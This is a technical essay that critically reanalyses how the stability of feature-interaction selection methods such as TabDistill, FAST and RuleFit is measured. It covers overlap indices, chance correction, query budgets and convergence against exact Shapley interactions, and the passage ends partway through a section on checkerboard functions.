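The 500-row reference list is an estimate. Suppose that with unlimited data the method would select a final list of eight interactions. If the 500-row list contains seven of those and the 100-row list contains six, the two lists may share five, six or seven entries. The measured overlap can therefore be lower or higher than six, the 100-row list's true agreement with the final list.

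A method can also select similar features across samples for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Two of the scoring rules that Haury and colleagues tested produced more stable gene lists than random selection but less accurate predictions. These rules tended to select genes with low activity, regardless of their relation to relapse. A method with this kind of bias will produce small-sample lists that match its large-sample list very closely.

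Ties are another possible cause. Sengupta and colleagues ran one version of MCIR on simulated household-energy data and compared its top ten features from samples of 200 to 3,000 rows with its top ten from the full data. The top tens matched perfectly at every size, but at 200 rows the complete ranking had zero correlation with the full-data ranking. Sengupta and colleagues say this combination can arise when there are many ties. If most features score exactly zero, a fixed tie-breaking rule such as column order will return the same ten features from any sample.

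For methods that estimate a value defined by a formula, such as an interaction index, the reference can instead be the exact value, which an analyst can calculate by querying the model on every possible mask. Overlap with this reference measures only estimation error, regardless of how good the model is.

The remaining option is to use a known truth as the reference. Overschie (2021), in *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms*, recommends synthetic datasets, whose creator decides which features matter. Researchers more often judge a ranking by training a predictive model on the selected features and measuring its accuracy. Overschie objects that different papers train different models, so their results can't be compared.

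Recovery rates need careful interpretation even when the relevant features are known. In the energy simulation, the version of MCIR whose top ten never changed recovered 77 percent of the relevant features, which is the most a list of ten could recover. The recovery rates from the full data are all multiples of 1/13, which implies 13 relevant features, and ten out of 13 is 77 percent, so every feature on the list was relevant. It's still not clear that the method deserves the credit, because breaking ties by column order would give the same result if the relevant features come first in the table.

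### Formulas for comparing two lists

Let k be the number of interactions on each list and o the overlap, the share of those k that appear on both. Many studies report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared interactions by the number that appear on at least one list. For lists of equal length,

Jaccard = o / (2 − o)

Two lists of eight with five interactions in common have an overlap of 0.625 and a Jaccard index of 5/11, or 0.45. Individual comparisons always rank in the same order on both measures, but averages may not. Overlaps of 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which converts to a Jaccard index of 0.60, whereas the corresponding Jaccard values, 0.33 and 1, average 0.67.

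The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared interactions by the length of the shorter list, so it equals 1 whenever the longer list contains all of the shorter one. A list with one interaction can therefore score 1 against a list of eight, although their Jaccard index would be only 0.125.

Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, set two requirements for a good measure. Its upper and lower limits should not depend on the length of the lists or the number of candidates, and random lists should always get the same value on average. Overlap and the Jaccard index fail the second requirement. If there are N candidates, each entry on one list has a probability of k/N of appearing on a random second list, so the chance overlap is k/N. Kuncheva's index, one of the most widely used measures, corrects for this:

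Kuncheva's index = (o − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

It equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Negative values mean that the lists share less than chance would predict.

In 2018, Sarah Nogueira, Konstantinos Sechidis and Gavin Brown extended this correction to any number of lists, which may differ in length. Suppose there are M lists with an average length of k̄, and a share p of them contain a given candidate. That candidate's selection variance is

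s² = M/(M − 1) · p(1 − p)

and the stability of the whole set of lists is

1 − (average of s² over all N candidates) / [(k̄/N)(1 − k̄/N)]

The denominator is the variance to expect if the method selected at random. Nogueira and colleagues required five properties of a measure:

- It works for lists of different lengths.
- It falls whenever the average selection variance rises.
- Its limits do not depend on the number of candidates or the length of the lists.
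- It reaches its maximum only when all the lists are identical.
- Its expected value is constant for random selection.

For two lists of equal length, their measure equals Kuncheva's index. Only the 2k(1 − o) candidates on exactly one list have nonzero variance, and each has s² = 1/2. These variances sum to k(1 − o), so the measure is 1 − (1 − o)/(1 − k/N), which rearranges to Kuncheva's formula.

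None of these formulas depends on the order of the entries, so losing the strongest interaction lowers the measured overlap as much as losing the eighth. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell propose a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It converts each ranking into weights that add up to 1, then calculates how far apart the two sets of weights are. In a ranking of eight candidates, the top one has a weight of 0.23 and the last 0.07.

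### The chance correction with few features

The correction matters a lot for the datasets in the TabDistill study because they all have fewer than ten features. The table shows how much two lists of eight would overlap by chance.

| Features | Pairs | Chance overlap | Pairs and triples | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.53 | 35 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.38 | 56 | 0.14 |
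| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 84 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.22 | 120 | 0.07 |

FAST chooses only from the pairs, while TabDistill can also choose triples. At 100 samples, Jia and colleagues report overlaps of 0.58 for FAST and 0.60 for TabDistill, which look nearly the same. With seven features, the corrected values would be

FAST: (0.58 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.32

TabDistill: (0.60 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.53

The same correction applies to the opening example of two lists of eight that share five interactions. Two random lists would share five or more about 9 percent of the time with 21 candidate interactions, but only about 0.07 percent of the time with 56.

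TabDistill's candidate set may also include groups of four, like the one on its Fiat 500 list. Adding all of them would raise the number of candidates from 56 to 91 and the corrected overlap from 0.53 to 0.56, so this uncertainty has little effect.

A bigger problem is that the published overlaps are averages over datasets with different numbers of features, so the corrected values above are only an illustration. Each dataset's overlap has to be corrected before averaging. Suppose FAST had an average overlap of 0.8 on a dataset with five features and 0.4 on one with nine. The 0.8 equals the chance level and becomes 0, while the 0.4 becomes 0.23, so the corrected average is 0.11. Treating both as seven-feature datasets and correcting their average of 0.6 would give 0.35.

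The test hardly works with very few features. Five features form ten pairs, and a list of eight leaves out only two of them. Two such lists must share at least six pairs, so the overlap can only be 0.75, 0.875 or 1. The corrected values are −0.25, 0.38 and 1, so replacing a single pair lowers the index from 1 to 0.38. Four features form only six pairs, too few to fill a list of eight. Sengupta and colleagues had the same problem with single features. Their energy simulation has 20 features, so any two top-20 lists are identical, and they therefore left that comparison out of one of their tables.

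Kuncheva's index also sets a low bar, because it assumes that a method would select interactions uniformly at random when there are no real ones to find. Shared rows violate that assumption, and so does a built-in preference for certain features, like the preference for low-activity genes. In the earlier example of pure noise, the overlap of 0.56 between a sample of 500 and 100 of its own rows would have a corrected value of 0.29, although no pair was better than any other. Shuffling the outcomes among the rows and repeating the whole test, with the same shared rows and the same method, would give a stricter baseline, because any overlap that remained could not come from real interactions.

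### Duplicates and near misses

Overlap formulas assume that each list contains k different items and that two items either match or don't. The top-ten lists for the Fiat 500 data show that both assumptions can fail for interactions. These lists come from three methods instead of three sample sizes, but the counting problems are the same.

| Rank | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, age | model, age | age, mileage |
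| 2 | model, age, mileage | model, latitude | age, mileage, longitude |
| 3 | age, mileage | model, longitude | mileage, longitude |
| 4 | age, latitude | engine power, latitude | age, latitude |
| 5 | model, age, latitude, longitude | age, mileage | age, mileage, latitude |
| 6 | model, age, latitude | age, latitude | model, age, mileage |
| 7 | model, mileage | age, longitude | model, age, mileage |
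| 8 | model, age, longitude | mileage, latitude | model, age, mileage |
| 9 | model, latitude | mileage, longitude | model, age, mileage |
| 10 | model, latitude, longitude | latitude, longitude | model, age, mileage |

The last five of RuleFit's ten entries are the same triple. Seven of the ten entries appear on TabDistill's list, an overlap of 0.7, but only three of TabDistill's ten appear on RuleFit's, an overlap of 0.3. Without the repeats, RuleFit has six interactions, three of which are on TabDistill's list. The Jaccard index is then 3/13, or 0.23, and the overlap coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5.

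RuleFit's top eight on this dataset contains only six different interactions. If the software for the sample-size test had removed the repeats and still divided by eight, RuleFit's overlap with itself would have been 0.75. Jia and colleagues report 1.00 for RuleFit at 500 samples, so the software may have counted repeats as matches, divided by the number of different interactions, or continued down the ranking until it had eight different ones. Counting repeats makes the overlap erratic, because one triple that fills five places can add or remove five matches at once.

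Near misses are harder to count. FAST and TabDistill have four exact matches. FAST also lists model with longitude, which TabDistill lists only within larger groups, such as model, latitude and longitude. FAST cannot return a triple, so this pair may be as close as it can get to the same finding. If a FAST pair counts as a match whenever some TabDistill group contains it, the overlap rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If a TabDistill entry counts as a match whenever it contains at least one FAST pair, nine of the ten entries match, for an overlap of 0.9.

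The looser rule makes chance matches much more likely. Of the 35 possible triples, 29 contain at least one of FAST's ten pairs, so a random triple would usually count as a match. The rule also equates finding a triple with finding a pair inside it, but Gao and Sun found that a pair inside a strong three-way interaction may have almost no strength of its own.

A compromise is to give partial credit according to how many features two interactions share. A pair and a triple that contains it share two of three features, so they would score 2/3. This rule also raises chance agreement, and Kuncheva's k/N no longer describes it. An analyst would have to estimate the new chance level by scoring many random lists the same way.

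### Counting correlated features as matches

Correlated features cause another kind of near miss. If two features carry almost the same information, a method may select one on the small sample and the other on the large sample. The lists then differ, although a reader might draw the same conclusion from both.

Sengupta and colleagues address this by grouping features whose correlation is at least 0.85 in absolute value. They replace each feature on a list with its group and calculate the Jaccard index for the groups. They used both the exact and the group-level index to compare top-30 lists of single features from part of the data with lists from all of it. Besides MCIR, they tested PCIR (an older score that ignores related features), SHAP (which divides credit for predictions among the features), and HSIC (a general measure of statistical dependence).

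| Method | Exact, 20% of rows | Group, 20% of rows | Exact, 60% of rows | Group, 60% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.585 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.655 |
| PCIR | 0.673 | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| SHAP | 0.644 | 0.574 | 0.747 | 0.694 |

With 20 percent of the rows, MCIR had the lowest exact agreement of the four methods but the highest group-level agreement. With 60 percent, MCIR scored lowest on both measures and HSIC scored highest, with 0.787 and 0.742. Sengupta and colleagues explain that MCIR can select different members of the same correlated group from different samples, which lowers only the exact score.

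But chance agreement may account for much of MCIR's score. The main text attributes these results to the smartphone data, with 561 features, while the appendix attributes them to an energy dataset with 41. Two random top-30 lists would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03 with 561 features and about 0.58 with 41. If the appendix is right, MCIR's exact score of 0.585 is about what random lists would produce, and its group-level score of 0.641 is barely better than chance, since the 41 features form 35 groups and random lists would score roughly 0.59 to 0.63 at the group level, depending on group sizes.

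Grouping can also lower agreement. PCIR and SHAP both scored lower at the group level, which can happen when several shared features belong to one group. Suppose two lists are {A₁, A₂, B} and {A₁, A₂, C}, where A₁ and A₂ are correlated. The lists share two of four features, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. After grouping, they become {A, B} and {A, C}, which share one of three groups, for an index of 0.33. In another experiment, on electricity demand in five Norwegian regions, grouping raised the score for MCIR's top eight features in four regions and lowered it slightly in the fifth.

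The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. In a separate test on the smartphone data, Sengupta and colleagues varied the correlation threshold from 0.60 to 0.95. SHAP had the highest group-level agreement at every threshold, between 0.92 and 0.98, while MCIR scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

Haury and colleagues also compared the gene lists by biological function. For each list of 100 genes, they found the ten most overrepresented functions, then compared these using a measure that counts related functions as similar. Two lists could therefore agree without sharing any genes. The results were still very similar to those for the genes themselves, and the same simple methods, which score each gene separately, were the most stable.

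Applying the group-level approach to interactions would raise a further difficulty. If latitude and longitude formed one group in the Fiat 500 data, "model, latitude" and "model, longitude" would count as the same interaction, which seems reasonable. But "latitude, longitude" would no longer count as an interaction, because both features would be in the same group, even though a car's location can affect its price in ways that neither coordinate captures alone. Grouping would also leave 15 pairs of groups instead of 21 pairs of features, which would raise the chance overlap of two lists of eight from 0.38 to 0.53.

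## A comparison of nine selection methods at five sample sizes

Jia and colleagues had a practical reason to try smaller samples. TabDistill explains every row separately, so at its usual budget of 500 masked predictions per row, explaining the 1,025 or so training rows of the Fiat 500 dataset takes about half a million predictions from TabPFN-2. A budget of 100 would save four-fifths of that work, provided the list of interactions stayed much the same. Jia and colleagues published these overlaps between each method's top eight interactions and its own top eight at 500 samples (at 500 itself, every method scores 1.00):

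| Method | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDistill with FBII (default) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| TabDistill with Fourier | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| TabDistill with FSII | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| TabDistill with Möbius | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| TabDistill with STII | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| TabDistill with BII | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| TabDistill with SII | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
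| FAST | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| RuleFit | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

All seven versions of TabDistill improve by 0.15 to 0.25 between 100 and 200 samples and reach at least 0.80 by 300. FAST hardly changes, though at 100 samples it is level with the TabDistill group and slightly ahead of BII and SII. RuleFit rises from 0.38 to about 0.5 and then levels off.

The default version, FBII, is one of the less stable of the seven. Its overlap averages 0.76 over the four smaller sample sizes, and only SII's is lower. Fourier and FSII have the highest averages, 0.84 and 0.83.

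Five of the seven versions have a lower overlap at 400 samples than at 300, although overlap should rise as a sample approaches the size of the reference sample. FBII's overlap falls the most, from 0.88 to 0.75. How meaningful these drops are depends on how many datasets were averaged.

### Five small datasets

Jia and colleagues describe the test data only as TabArena regression datasets, meaning those with a numerical outcome such as a price. They used only datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) lists 51 datasets, of which 13 are for regression. Only five of those 13 meet both limits.

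The published overlaps point to the same number. If each average covers one run on each of five datasets, with eight interactions per run, it must be a multiple of 1/40, or 0.025. Rounded to two decimals, such a number can end only in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8. Of the 28 TabDistill entries below 500 samples, 27 fit, and the exception is Fourier's 0.89. If the last digits were random, a fit this good would occur about once in 80,000 times. It is still an inference that Jia and colleagues averaged one run on each of five datasets, but a fairly safe one for TabDistill. The 0.89 could arise if SPEX found fewer than eight interactions on one dataset.

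The inference is weaker for the two older methods. Five of eight entries fit, about as many as chance would produce, while FAST's 0.59 and RuleFit's 0.54 and 0.51 do not. Jia and colleagues may have repeated those runs, or counted RuleFit's duplicate entries in a way that changes the denominator.

If each average covers 40 places, a difference of 0.025 is one interaction on one dataset, and FBII's drop between 300 and 400 samples is five interactions. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so this drop in the wrong direction is the best available indication of the noise. Fourier and FSII lead FBII by less than that at 100 samples, by four interactions and two respectively, so the table is weak evidence about which of the seven indices is the most stable. The gap between TabDistill and FAST is larger, since even the lowest TabDistill entry is about seven interactions above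 FAST from 200 samples on.

Five datasets are also few compared with related work. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) used all 51 TabArena datasets to look for dataset properties that predict which kind of model will do best. It found almost no dependable pattern and gave the small number of datasets as one possible reason.

### FAST is close to the chance level

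Knowing the datasets makes it possible to estimate the chance overlap, which depends on the number of features. The TabArena list appears to count the outcome as a feature. It gives the Fiat 500 data eight features, where Jia and colleagues count seven, and it gives 24 for the credit dataset that Gao and Sun describe as having 23. Subtracting one from each count gives the following chance levels for lists of eight:

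| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs | Chance overlap | Pairs and triples | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to fish | 907 | 6 | 15 | 0.53 | 35 | 0.23 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 84 | 0.10 |
| Health insurance costs | 1,338 | 6 | 15 | 0.53 | 35 | 0.23 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Used Fiat 500s | 1,538 | 7 | 21 | 0.38 | 56 | 0.14 |
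| Average | | | | 0.51 | | 0.22 |

FAST selects only pairs, so two random FAST lists would have an average overlap of 0.51. Its published overlaps are 0.55 to 0.60. Each is an average over five datasets, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so random lists would reach 0.60 roughly one time in fifteen. No single FAST entry is therefore clearly better than chance. If the four entries come from separate samples, they are clearly better than chance when taken together, because four such entries from random lists would rarely average 0.58.

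FAST's average overlap of 0.58 could arise if it always found the same two strong pairs on each dataset and filled the other six places at random. Many other explanations are possible, but this one shows how a method could reliably find the most important interactions and still score poorly on a list of eight.

The TabDistill versions can also select triples, which lowers their chance overlap to 0.22. TabDistill appears twice below because its lists might consist mostly of pairs, in which case 0.22 is too low a baseline. Applying Kuncheva's formula to the averages gives a weighted average of the index over the five datasets, with more weight on datasets where chance overlap is low.

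| Method and assumed candidates | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST, pairs | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| TabDistill with FBII, pairs and triples | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| TabDistill with FBII, pairs only | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| RuleFit, pairs and triples | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

With 200 or more samples, the gap between TabDistill and FAST remains after the correction under either assumption. If TabDistill chooses among triples, the corrected gap is wider than the gap in raw overlaps. At 100 samples, the result depends on the assumption. The raw scores are nearly equal (0.60 and 0.58), and they remain so after the correction if TabDistill's lists are mostly pairs.

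The correction also reverses the order of FAST and RuleFit. RuleFit has the lowest raw overlap at every size, but it can choose from many more groups than FAST. RuleFit's corrected values are approximate because a list with repeated entries has no simple chance level.

Part of Fourier's lead may also come from chance agreement. Fourier gives triples less weight than BII does, so its lists probably contain more pairs, and lists of pairs agree more often by chance. At 100 samples, Fourier has an overlap of 0.70 and BII 0.55. If Fourier had listed only pairs while BII chose freely among pairs and triples, the overlaps corrected for chance would be 0.39 and 0.42, and Fourier would no longer lead. The true mix is probably less extreme. Jia and colleagues could settle this by publishing the orders of the selected interactions.

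### Rows for some methods, queries for others

This comparison assumes that all nine methods went through the same test. They may not have, because Jia and colleagues don't make clear whether the samples were rows of data or SPEX queries. They discuss the results under a heading about a limited SPEX query budget and conclude that TabDistill's lists "under smaller query budgets" stay close to those from 500 query samples.

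The SPEX software's terminology suggests that the sample sizes count model queries. Its developers' *Spectral Explainer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the same seven indices that Jia and colleagues compared and uses "samples" to mean masking patterns. The setting *sample_budget* limits the number of masked predictions, and the user supplies the data separately. The reference size of 500 also matches the SPEX budget in Jia and colleagues' main experiments.

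Each of the five datasets could also have supplied a sample of 500 rows, because TabArena admits only datasets with at least 500 training rows.

The overlaps are hard to reconcile with the query budgets at first sight. A table with five features has 32 possible masks, and six, seven and eight features give 64, 128 and 256. A budget of 100 queries therefore exceeds the number of masks on three of the five datasets, a budget of 200 does so on four, and a budget of 400 does so on all five. If SPEX covered every mask whenever its budget allowed, it would return the same list as at 500 queries on those datasets, assuming that TabPFN-2 gave the same predictions each time. The average overlap would then be at least 0.60 at 100 queries, at least 0.80 at 200, and 1.00 at 400. But BII and SII are below 0.60 at 100 queries, BII, SII and STII are below 0.80 at 200, and all seven versions are well below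 1.00 at 400.

But SPEX doesn't work through the masks one by one. It generates them from random codes, and with few features the codes produce the same mask repeatedly. Kang and colleagues give the number of queries as at most

C(p + 1)2ᵇ

where C is the number of ways SPEX sorts coefficients into bins (three by default), 2ᵇ is the number of bins in each, and p is the number of flip patterns that the error-correcting code supplies. They note that for large numbers of features nearly all of these queries are different. With eight features they cannot be. In a worked example of the method of Kang and colleagues in the shapiq software, a budget of 500 for eight features leads to 384 queries, although only 256 different masks exist. At least 128 of the queries are therefore repeats, and some masks may never come up.

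Under the formula, each extra unit of b also doubles the number of queries, so two nearby budgets can lead to the same number, and part of a budget can go unused, as with the 500 in the example. The example's code also has a general budget of 200, with a comment that SPEX needs more, so 100 may be too small for the method to work as intended. The sharp improvement between 100 and 200 samples would fit this explanation, but it would also fit the row explanation, since TabPFN-2 would have twice as much data.

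FAST makes no masked predictions, so its samples must have been rows. Its flat overlaps suggest that the smaller samples were not subsets of the 500. In the earlier example of pure noise, sharing 400 of 500 rows was enough to raise the overlap to about 0.8. That figure is only a rough guide because FAST's score is not a simple average over rows, but FAST's overlap of 0.60 is far below it.

The most natural interpretation is that smaller samples meant less data for FAST and RuleFit but only fewer queries for TabDistill. In that case, the comparison does not show that TabDistill is more stable than FAST when data are scarce. If the samples were rows for every method, the comparison is fair, but it does not support the conclusion Jia and colleagues draw about small query budgets. They have released their code in a repository named tab-distill, and the script that produced the overlaps would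 show which interpretation is correct.

### The most stable lists are not the most useful

Jia and colleagues also measured how useful each method's interactions are for prediction, using a much larger set of 35 regression and 44 classification datasets. They trained an explainable boosting machine with each method's top interactions and ranked the nine resulting models on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank. They repeated this for lists of one to eight interactions. They scored regression models by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual outcomes, and classification models by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

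| Method | Average overlap, 100 to 400 | MAE rank, all list lengths | MAE rank, eight interactions | F1 rank, all list lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.84 | 4.61 | 5.68 | 3.41 |
| FSII | 0.83 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.14 |
| Möbius | 0.81 | 3.71 | 4.48 | 3.06 |
| BII | 0.78 | 4.28 | 4.60 | 3.05 |
| STII | 0.77 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 2.96 |
| FBII (default) | 0.76 | 3.52 | 4.23 | 3.05 |
| SII | 0.71 | 4.08 | 4.20 | 3.12 |
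| FAST | 0.58 | 4.64 | 4.91 | 3.81 |
| RuleFit | 0.48 | 5.16 | 4.71 | 4.31 |

Of the seven TabDistill versions, Fourier has the most stable lists but the worst MAE rank. With eight interactions per list, as in the overlap test, its MAE rank is the worst of all nine methods. FBII has the best MAE rank overall, but its overlap is nearly the lowest of the seven versions.

Stability and predictive rank have a weak positive rank correlation (0.33) across all nine methods, but only because FAST and RuleFit come last on both. Among the seven TabDistill versions, the correlation is −0.43. Unrelated rankings of seven methods would often produce a correlation that strong, so the data do not show that stable indices predict worse. They also do not support choosing an index by its overlap.

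Fourier's weakness comes from the later entries on its lists. When the model may use only one interaction, Fourier has an MAE rank of 1.61, slightly better than FBII's 1.82. With eight interactions, Fourier's rank worsens to 5.68, compared with 4.23 for FBII. An overlap score can't show this because it weights every place on the list equally.

Jia and colleagues credit FBII with high stability, but they mean that its predictive rank changes little as the list grows from one interaction to eight. The variance of its MAE rank is 0.60, compared with 1.88 for Fourier. FBII has the steadiest predictive rank of the seven indices, but its selection of interactions is among the least steady.

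The overlaps come from five datasets and the MAE ranks from 35, so the two columns do not describe the same lists. The summary ranks also differ somewhat from the detailed ones. Averaging the published MAE ranks for one to eight interactions gives Fourier 4.27 instead of 4.61, which puts it ahead of BII, and gives FBII 3.31 instead of 3.52, though FBII ranks first either way. Ties are also common, meaning that several methods led to equally good models on many datasets. Nine ranks without ties average 5, but the MAE ranks average 4.1 and the F1 ranks 3.3, as happens when tied methods all receive the best rank among them.

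The choice of interactions also matters less as the list gets longer. With one interaction, FBII's MAE rank is 1.7 places better than FAST's and 4.9 better than RuleFit's. With eight, those leads shrink to 0.7 and 0.5. The overlap test therefore uses the list length at which a change in the list is least likely to affect predictions. Overlaps for the top one, two or three interactions would be more informative about the choices that matter for a short, readable model, but Jia and colleagues do not report them.

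When the SPEX budget varies from 100 to 500, the reported average rank of each index by predictive performance stays within about 0.5 on the TabArena regression datasets. FBII's list at 100 samples differs from its reference list in about three of eight places, so a substantial change in the list seems to have had only a small effect on how well the final model predicts.

Half a rank matters because only 1.1 ranks separate the best of the seven indices from the worst on MAE. It could mean that an index moved two or three places on one of the five datasets and did not move on the others. Ranks can also hide a loss of accuracy. If every index produced a worse model at 100 queries and Jia and colleagues ranked the indices against each other at each budget, the ranks would not change. The errors would show this loss, but Jia and colleagues report them only for the Fiat 500 data, where they compared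 methods instead of budgets. The mean absolute errors there were 536 for TabDistill, 540 for FAST and 546 for RuleFit, a spread of less than 2 percent even though the lists were very different.

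## Overlap with exact or converged answers as model queries increase

If the model and data stay fixed and only the number of queries grows, any change in the selected interactions comes from estimation error. With few features, an analyst can also compare them with exact scores, although computing these for even 14 features takes 16,384 masked predictions.

### The square-root law

Many estimators of interaction scores average the results of randomly chosen queries. Suppose each query gives the true score plus an independent error with variance σ². The errors in a sum of n queries have a total variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error, or typical size of the error in the average, is therefore

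σ / √n

Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

The error falls faster if the estimator never repeats a mask. When it draws n different masks from N possible ones, the standard error is also multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). For seven features and 100 of the 128 masks, this factor is 0.47, and it reaches zero when the estimator has covered every mask.

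The selected set improves less evenly than the scores because it also depends on the margin, the gap in score between the last interaction selected and the first one left out. Suppose the true margin is 0.05, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.25 at 10 queries. The estimates then put the two interactions in the wrong order 44 percent of the time with 10 queries, 33 percent with 100, 8 percent with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000. Overlap can therefore improve little with the first tenfold increase in queries and much more with the next.

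### How quickly CBFI scores converge

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured this kind of convergence for a method called case-based feature importance, or CBFI. To score how strongly one feature interacts with all the others, CBFI compares the row being explained, x, with a randomly drawn background row, z:

d = f(x) − f(x with the feature's value from z) − f(z with the feature's value from x) + f(z)

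The first two terms give the feature's effect when the other features take their values from x. The last two subtract its effect when the others take their values from z. If the feature does not interact with any other feature, the two effects are equal and d is zero. The interaction score is the average of d over n background rows.

Oh calculated this score 30 times at each of several values of n, for five rows from each of six datasets, using six kinds of model. The table gives medians as a share of the feature's importance, which is its average effect in the context of x.

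| Background rows | Spread across the 30 repeats | Deviation from a run with 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 0.151 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.108 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.034 | 0.019 |

The spread closely follows the square-root law. Going from 10 to 500 rows should reduce it by a factor of √50, or about 7.1, and it falls by a factor of 7.4.

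The deviation from the 1,000-row run is much smaller at first and then stops falling. This would happen if Oh averaged the 30 repeats before comparing them with the reference, which would give deviations of about 0.035 at 10 rows and 0.019 at 100, as in the table. Thirty repeats of 100 rows use 3,000 rows, three times as many as the reference run, so most of the remaining deviation would be the reference's own error, which more rows in the repeats cannot remove. A single 100-row run has a typical error of about 0.08, so it is less precise than the 0.019 suggests. Errors in a reference list can make overlap level off in the same way.

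Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, reports a similar study with 50 runs per setting. The spread averages 0.4 to 0.6 at 10 background samples and often falls below 0.1 by 100. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they are shares of the interaction score. When that score is close to zero, the relative spread can be very large even if the absolute error is small. Under the square-root law, a spread of 0.4 to 0.6 would fall only to between 0.13 and 0.19 at 100 samples, so the models that reach 0.1 probably started below the average.

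Both studies use 100 samples as a practical default, which may be enough to estimate the size of one feature's interaction effect but not to rank similar interactions.

### Precision against exact Shapley interactions

Researchers studying Shapley-based indices have compared selected sets with exact answers more directly. They usually measure precision at k, the share of the k interactions with the largest estimated scores that are also among the k with the largest exact scores. They rank by absolute value, so strong negative interactions count too. Precision at k is calculated the same way as overlap, but the exact reference set has no sampling error.

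In *SVARM-IQ*, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) used precision at ten to test three ways of estimating the Shapley interaction index (SII). They explained a language model's ratings of 14-word movie reviews and an image model's classifications of pictures divided into 16 patches. These inputs were small enough that they could query every mask, up to 65,536 per picture, to get the exact scores.

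Permutation sampling, the oldest of the three estimators, reveals the features one at a time in a random order. For SII, it can update a pair's score only if the two features are adjacent in that order, so with 16 features, each order updates the scores of only 15 of the 120 pairs.

SVARM-IQ uses every query for every pair. For a given pair, it groups the masked predictions by which of the two features the mask keeps and how many other features it keeps. It then averages the predictions in each group and combines the averages into the pair's score. Predictions within a group tend to be similar, so a few queries are enough for a fairly good average. SVARM-IQ also evaluates all the masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features, since random draws would often repeat them. With a budget of 2ⁿ queries, it covers every mask and gives exact scores.

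For a pair's SII score, Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing the size of each mask,

expected squared error ≤ (2 / B) × (sum of the variances within the groups)

where B is the number of queries left after some preliminary ones. The typical error is the square root of this, so it again falls at least as fast as 1/√B.

In their experiments, SVARM-IQ had higher precision at ten than permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ, an estimator from the year before, for both pairs and triples. Its advantage appeared early because its precision rose steeply at small query budgets. In one example with 16 patches, SVARM-IQ used 5,000 queries (7.6 percent of all masks), and its scores for single patches and pairs looked almost identical to the exact ones. With the same budget, permutation sampling produced scores that were visibly wrong.

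The best estimator depends on the index. For Faith-Shapley (FSII), an older regression-based method had lower errors than SVARM-IQ. Two indices can therefore have different overlaps at the same budget only because one has a better estimator.

Chance agreement is a smaller problem here than in the TabDistill comparison. With 14 features, there are 91 pairs and 364 triples, so random lists of ten would have a precision of 0.11 for pairs and 0.03 for triples.

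### When replacement values add their own error

Querying every mask gives exact scores only if each masked prediction is exact. For tabular data, these predictions are usually approximate because each one is an average over a limited number of background rows.

Oh tested the effect on rankings of pairs, using a random forest and data from a function with eight features and two interacting pairs. Oh explained ten rows ten times each, drawing new background rows every time. One method was k-SII, a version of SII whose scores add up to the prediction. In Oh's main benchmark, it used all 256 masks with 100 background rows.

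Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.77 between repeats for k-SII and 0.86 for the pairwise version of CBFI. The scores of the truly interacting pairs varied by 31 and 27 percent, respectively. A third method, TreeSHAP-IQ, computes interactions directly from the trees' structure and gave the same ranking every time.

CBFI's lead over k-SII may reflect only its larger sample. In the main benchmark, CBFI used 200 background rows, twice as many as k-SII. If the stability test used the same settings, the square-root law implies that 200 rows would have reduced k-SII's variation to about 22 percent. Most of the 28 pairs have no true interaction, so τ partly measures the order of pairs that should not be listed.

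Errors in the masked predictions can also create interactions that the model does not have. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed this with checkerboard functions, which equal 0 on white squares and 1 on black ones. On a three-dimensional board, the color can't be predicted from two coordinates without the third, so the function has one three-way interaction and no others. They used ten features, two to ten of which determined the color. They queried all 1,024 masks and averaged each prediction over 100 to 1,000,000 random rows.

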